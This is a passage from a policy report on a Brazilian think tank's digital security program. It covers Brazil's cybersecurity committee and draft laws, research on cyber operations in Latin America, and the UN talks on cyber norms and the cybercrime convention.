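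The Justice Ministry and the Ministry of Management voted against Anatel. The Justice Ministry's representative argued that few countries combined the two roles and that cybersecurity spanned 18 sectors, of which Anatel knew one. The Ministry of Management's representative expected confusion inside government because, if Anatel took over cybersecurity and the GSI kept information security, the same ministry official would take instructions from both. A software industry association voted for Anatel but worried about the influence of the large telephone companies.

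The dispute over the GSI had changed by 2025, when the GSI itself was proposing a civilian regulator as the national authority. The GSI would keep its role in information security and continue to lead CNCiber.

The committee also unanimously approved a draft general law on cybersecurity, covering companies as well as government. The Senate was considering its own bill, PL 4.752/2025, which covers only the public sector, according to CNCiber's minutes. Most of it concerns a digital security programme that public bodies could join voluntarily, and it would help to pay for a national authority. The Senate's constitution and justice committee approved the bill on 10 December 2025, based on a report by Hamilton Mourão, a retired general and former vice-president. The science and technology committee can pass it on the Senate's behalf and send it to the lower house. That committee had not yet voted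 when it held a public hearing on the bill on 30 June 2026 (Senado Federal, 2026).

CNCiber approved its draft before the public could read it. In March 2026 the São Paulo industry federation persuaded the other members to publish the text, but some resisted its request for a public hearing. Anatel's representative pointed out that the committee would have to answer every suggestion, and preferred a presentation on how it had reached its proposals. One of the civil society representatives thought hearings in Congress would be enough.

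Critics responded once they had the text. IRIS's *Minuta de Anteprojeto da Lei Geral de Ciberseguranca CNCiber* (2026), an analysis by a Brazilian internet research institute, objected that the proposed authority would have broad powers to regulate, inspect and punish, and that it was unclear how these fitted with the powers of existing regulators and the work of CGI.br. CGI.br's *Nota pública sobre o atual debate regulatório em torno da segurança cibernética* called for the different sectors to help find a solution. Hurel's advice to reconsider a law was not followed, but her fear that it would become entangled with disinformation does not seem to have come true so far.

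### Did the program cause any of this?

There is no public evidence that the Digital Security Program caused any of these changes. E-Ciber 2020 already included the national council when Hurel published her analysis, and she reported that many people doubted the council would ever exist. A 2010 GSI document had already called for a national policy based on consensus with those affected. The 2018 paper came before E-Ciber 2020, but others also wanted a multistakeholder body. CyberBRICS's *Professor Luca Belli appointed member of the new Brazilian Cybersecurity Committee*, from a project at the Getulio Vargas Foundation, says the government "fully integrated" the suggestion of a multisectoral committee into its new policy. CyberBRICS has an interest in saying so, but the institute has no better documented claim to influence.

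The best evidence of influence is in the appointments and nominations to CNCiber. The minister of the Institutional Security Office (GSI) appointed Hurel to one of the committee's three civil society seats through *Ordinance No. 6, of February 9, 2024*, after she had left the institute. Her seat gave her a place in the foreign ministry's group on Brazil's international role, but not in the group that wrote E-Ciber 2025. When the committee drew up nominations for 2025 to 2027, it put Hurel first on the civil society list, with Lobato as her alternate. Two other organisations, CEBRI and ITS, had proposed them.

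Officials evidently respected the program's former researchers, and Hurel could vote on the new strategy as a full member of the committee. It is unknown whether she changed any of it. The committee recorded its December 2024 amendments in a document with tracked changes, and in March 2026 its secretariat promised to put the working groups' papers online. Those drafts might show whether she did, if they identify who proposed each change.

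## The program at the United Nations: cyber norms and the cybercrime treaty

In 2022 the Digital Security Program worked on two sets of talks at the United Nations, one on how states should behave towards each other in cyberspace and the other on a treaty against cybercrime. In Brazil, its staff could cite CGI.br as proof that people outside government can help make policy. At the UN, however, only governments decide, and in the talks on state behaviour a single government could bar an organisation from attending.

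### Brazil and the 11 norms

The UN began this work in small Groups of Governmental Experts (GGE). Six have met since 2004, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, and the last had 25 member countries. The 2015 group agreed on 11 voluntary norms. Under one, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, in breach of international law. Under others, they should help a country under attack and not knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful acts online. No court enforces the norms, but governments can cite them when they accuse each other.

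In 2019 the UN opened a second forum, the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), to all member states. Many diplomats saw it as a Russian success against the US-backed GGE and feared that endless debate would undo the norms. Hurel points out that the first OEWG instead endorsed the norms, and that more than 100 non-governmental organisations (NGOs) contributed as observers. Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador, chaired a second OEWG from 2021 to 2025.

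Brazil chaired the GGE twice, including the group that wrote the norms. Its diplomats describe Brazil as a bridge-builder between Western governments, which mostly want to apply existing law and norms, and Russia and its partners, which want a new binding treaty. Brazil's legal position, published in 2021, partly agrees with each side. It accepts that the UN Charter's ban on the use of force covers cyber operations if a state is responsible and the impact resembles that of a physical attack, but recommends that states update their shared understanding of force and aggression to include cyberattacks. It also treats the interception of another country's telecommunications as a violation of sovereignty, which is unsurprising because the United States had spied on a Brazilian president.

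### "Beyond the Great Powers"

Hurel reported in *Beyond the Great Powers*, published in January 2022, that as of September 2021 that document was the only official one of its kind from Latin America. Her paper is the program's main theoretical work on the region. She argues that research on cyber operations concentrates on a handful of powerful countries and misreads the rest in three ways. It treats cyber conflict as a matter between states, although private companies run much of the infrastructure and produce most of the knowledge about threats. It lets a few governments decide which institutions and concepts count. It also classes other countries as "swing states" or "middle powers" and measures them against the leaders.

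Her regional cases suggest that the term "cyber operation" means something different in Latin America. In Washington it brings to mind a military command striking a foreign adversary, but she finds that in Latin America the police and other public security bodies carry out most of these operations, usually as part of a criminal investigation. When North Korean hackers known as BeagleBoyz targeted banks in at least eight Latin American countries in 2020, US agencies named the culprit and incident responders in the region passed on the American alert. Governments there rarely accuse another state in public. Brazil did so after the Snowden revelations, and Venezuela has blamed the United States for a blackout in 2019 and for an attack that took the Bank of Venezuela offline for five days in 2021.

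Hurel worries that police forces are acquiring intrusive tools with little oversight. Mexico reportedly spent more than US$160 million on Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, and used it against specific groups. In May 2021, Brazil's Justice Ministry invited bids for software to gather open-source intelligence, and NSO's offer caused a national row.

The cases support her claim about the police better than her claim about theory. She does not show that any particular theory of great-power rivalry makes wrong predictions, and two of her best examples, the Snowden affair and the North Korean thefts, involve powerful or hostile states. She also avoids assuming that the region has its own approach. Only seven of the 35 members of the Organization of American States had answered a questionnaire on how international law applies to cyber operations, so there was little of a regional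 view to describe.

In 2014, the institute's researchers wanted Brazil to move resources from the army to the police. Hurel's paper complicates that position by showing what can happen when police forces get the tools without supervision. The two arguments are compatible only if a government pays for both detectives and oversight of their work.

### Three offers and four requests

On 27 July 2022, the Igarapé Institute addressed the OEWG in New York at a session set aside for non-state groups. Its *Statement on the dedicated stakeholder session of the Open-Ended Working Group* (2022) lists three services that such groups can provide, particularly in developing countries.

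They can map incidents from public sources where a government has outsourced its security and has no full record. The institute was doing this for ransomware and for attacks on Brazil's electoral infrastructure. It linked this mapping to norm 13(b), under which states should consider all relevant information about an incident, and suggested that the maps could support public attribution, the open naming of whoever was responsible. A list of incidents helps only modestly with attribution, which depends on technical evidence about the attacker.

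Non-state groups can also map a country's institutions, as the institute had done with its Brazilian Cybersecurity Portal. The institute did not tie this mapping to a numbered norm, but thought it could help officials fill in UN surveys and find the right contacts.

Third, the institute offered to bring agencies and other sectors together to exchange good practice, which it linked to norm 13(d) on information exchange.

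The institute then made four requests about the OEWG's draft progress report:

- a reference to the Women, Peace and Security agenda, the UN's programme for involving women in decisions about conflict;
- a commitment to human rights in the introduction, and a mention of the harm that cyber threats do to human rights defenders, civil society groups and universities;
- an explanation of when attacks on critical infrastructure threaten international peace and security, judged by their scope, scale and speed, with ransomware and attacks on healthcare as examples;
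- a reference to cooperation among developing countries, and between them and richer ones, in capacity building.

The second request contains a slip. The institute cited norm 13(d) again as the one on human rights, but that norm is 13(e).

The timing was also poor. On the day the institute spoke, Gafoor (2022), in *Letter from OEWG Chair*, sent governments a revised draft, and two days later they adopted its passages on gender and human rights unchanged. It is unclear whether he finished the draft before or after the institute spoke.

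### What became of the requests

The request on capacity building succeeded at once. The adopted report, in the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2022), recalls the value of "South-South, South-North, triangular, and regionally focused cooperation". States had already approved similar language in 2021, in a paragraph the institute had cited, so they conceded nothing new. They repeated the point in the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025).

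States took longer to address ransomware. Suto (2022), in *Updates on UN OEWG on Cybersecurity*, a summary for the International Chamber of Commerce, noted that the 2022 report did not specifically mention it. By July 2025 states had agreed that the growing frequency, scale and severity of ransomware attacks may affect international peace and security. That is close to what the institute wanted, although states set no threshold. But Australia, Chile, Costa Rica, Indonesia and others had jointly proposed naming ransomware in 2022, when Costa Rica had just suffered a severe attack by the Conti group. Governments with that experience had reason to raise the issue without a think tank's prompting.

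The institute got almost nothing on human rights. Both reports mention them once, in the same list of topics that states might discuss under international law. The final report refers to harm to individuals and to people in vulnerable situations, but it does not name human rights defenders. Many others had asked for more. APC, an international network of groups working on internet rights, raised human rights and gender at the 2022 session. Global Partners Digital (2025), R3D of Mexico and Fundación Karisma of Colombia were still calling for clearer references to human rights law in July 2025.

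Neither report names the Women, Peace and Security agenda. The 2022 report welcomed women's participation, and the 2025 report added the need for a gender perspective on threats.

The final report included two of the four requests. One appeared in language that states had already accepted, and the other had the support of several governments, so it would be unfair to credit the institute with either. It would also be unfair to blame the institute for the two that failed, since larger coalitions failed too.

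In her September 2022 article, Hurel judged that the first report showed very little progress on substance. States adopted it because they could attach explanations of their disagreements. She wanted them to write guidance on carrying out the existing norms before adding new ones. States have since drafted a voluntary checklist of practical steps but left it for the OEWG's successor to finish. Russia has kept pressing for more. At the successor's first session in July 2026, its delegation put particular emphasis on legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

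### The veto on outside groups

Under the rules the OEWG agreed in April 2022, NGOs without consultative status at the UN could attend as observers unless a state objected. The objecting state had to identify itself to the chair but did not have to give a reason. Pytlak (2022), in *Consensus, multilateralism, and cyber peace*, counted 71 organisations accepted and more than 30 refused. Hurel attributed 27 of the refusals to Russia. She named Microsoft, Chatham House and FIRST, the global association of incident response teams, among the groups that could not contribute.

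Ukraine objected to a few groups based in Russia, saying it believed they had ties to the Russian government. Russia gave no reason for its own objections, but complained that the United States had not given its cyber expert a visa to attend. China added that some Chinese civil society groups had also been unable to get visas.

In March 2026, as states were organising the new permanent forum, Russia's delegate argued that the forum's working groups exist mainly for government experts, who have enough expertise and do not ordinarily need outside briefings. The delegate said that any briefing should therefore require states' consent and that only accredited NGOs should give one, according to UN Transcripts' *Organizational Session, Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), an automatic transcript. China was concerned about politicised NGOs, according to Digital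 Watch's summary of the July 2025 talks.

This objection has some merit. Governments are negotiating over their own military and intelligence powers, and the RUSI paper on UN norms makes a similar point about why they dislike being observed. Some NGOs do come to New York to criticise particular states. But the objection is hard to apply to FIRST, whose members deal with technical incidents. The first OEWG also reached agreement despite its openness. The second had fewer outside participants and produced a first report with little substance, but the war in Ukraine is a better explanation for that than who attended.

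### A permanent forum

The OEWG's successor is the Global Mechanism, a permanent body on the same subject. UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) describes it as perhaps the most significant of the group's innovations, which also include a worldwide directory of contacts for cyber emergencies. Brazil has remained active in the UN talks. In March 2026, Germany's delegate mentioned a Brazilian proposal to assess capacity building. Hurel's *Brazil-EU Cyber Cooperation* treats Brazil's work with the European Union as crucial to stability, even though the two sometimes differ.

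The new rules on participation are a little better than the old ones. Accreditation lasts for a five-year cycle, and the chair may let NGOs speak in the main sessions after governments have finished. If a state objects to a group, the chair can consult for up to three months to try to resolve the objection. The chair can then propose admitting the group only if there is consensus, which the objecting state can withhold. The rules also require outsiders to be "apolitical", which gives a hostile government another ground for complaint. States kept the veto, although ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and peace, had asked them to abolish it as a priority.

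On 17 July 2026, three days before the first full session, more than 30 organisations and experts protested at an "unprecedented number of objections" to stakeholders taking part. Their protest appears in Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026). According to UN Transcripts (2026), 14 groups had asked to speak at the meeting for accredited groups the following week.

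The next dispute is over the working groups, where states are supposed to discuss issues in detail. The 2025 agreement says that experts will come from a pool nominated by states, and its accreditation rule covers only full sessions and review conferences. Russia wants accreditation to apply to the experts as well, which would extend its veto to them. Canada, which spoke before Russia at the March 2026 meeting, argued that informal meetings follow different rules and that an overwhelming majority of states consider outside contributions essential. Canada has the better reading of the text, but the forum decides by consensus.

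### The cybercrime consultation

The other negotiations, for a UN convention on cybercrime, began in 2022 after a Russian initiative. The Council of Europe already had a cybercrime treaty, the Budapest Convention of 2001. Ten countries in the Americas belonged to it in spring 2022, and Brazil joined at the end of that year at the members' invitation.

On 27 April 2022 the program and Chatham House, a London policy institute, held an online consultation for more than 30 non-state participants from across the Americas. Chatham House's *Towards inclusive cybercrime policymaking* (2022) summarises the participants' views without naming who held them, so readers cannot tell how many people shared each view.

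Most participants wanted a short list of offences. They agreed that the treaty should cover cyber-dependent crimes, which are impossible without a computer, such as locking a hospital's files with ransomware. They did not agree on how many cyber-enabled crimes to include, which are older crimes that computers make easier, such as selling cocaine through a social network. Participants feared overlapping laws and, above all, offences based on content, because governments in many countries had used cybercrime laws against online speech under the pretext of fighting "fake news".

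They also wanted precise wording. Researchers who look for security flaws already face prosecution in parts of Latin America, and a loose definition of illegal access could make that worse. They wanted police requests for data to be narrow, necessary and proportionate, with no bulk collection. Small internet providers might struggle with new duties to retain data, particularly where these conflicted with national law. Participants considered training a precondition for a good treaty, since some countries in the region had trouble even formatting data requests properly. Better access to foreign data would help little if a country's own agencies did not work together, a problem familiar from the program's work in Brazil.

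Governments that wanted a broader treaty had a practical argument. Colombia, for example, wanted it to cover drug trafficking. A trafficker's messages may be stored on a server in another country, and detectives need them whether or not the law calls the offence a cybercrime. A treaty limited to hacking would not help with most of those investigations. Many governments had also played no part in drafting the Budapest Convention. Russia has long objected that one of the convention's articles lets investigators obtain data stored in another country without asking its government, as long as whoever lawfully controls the data consents.

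### The treaty that states adopted

The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, and each side got part of what it wanted. The convention's fairly short list of offences covers illegal access, interception, interference with data and systems, misuse of hacking tools, forgery, fraud, child sexual abuse material, grooming, sharing intimate images without consent, and money laundering. The list leaves out drug trafficking and extremism, which Russia had included in its first draft, and is close to what most participants had asked for.

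The powers to gather evidence are much broader. Countries can ask each other for electronic evidence of any serious crime, which the convention defines as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. That meets Colombia's need. It also covers speech offences in any country that punishes them severely enough, although a government may refuse a request it believes is meant to punish someone for their political opinions.

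The convention gives security researchers little protection. It encourages countries to recognise researchers' legitimate work as a way of preventing crime, as far as national law allows. It also lets countries limit the offence of illegal access to people with dishonest intent, but does not require them to, so researchers whose national laws do not protect them are no safer than before.

The convention requires national safeguards on data access to respect proportionality, but it also gives police powers to collect traffic data and intercept messages in real time. It has a chapter on training and technical assistance, though rich countries need only consider giving it, according to their means. This is much weaker than the precondition that participants had in mind.

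Again, the program was one of many groups involved. Chatham House was holding similar consultations around the world, and human rights groups and large technology companies had been making the same objections to Russia's early proposals. All of them may have helped keep the list of offences short, but the Western governments that also wanted a short list probably had more influence.

Brazil signed the convention in Hanoi in October 2025, so it has accepted both treaties in principle. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed by December 2026, but only three had ratified it, and 40 must do so to bring it into force. The United States had not signed. States are to meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating an additional protocol, which Propp regards as another opportunity for Russia to pursue its efforts to control information.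 The offences that the 2022 participants most wanted to keep out could come up again at that meeting.
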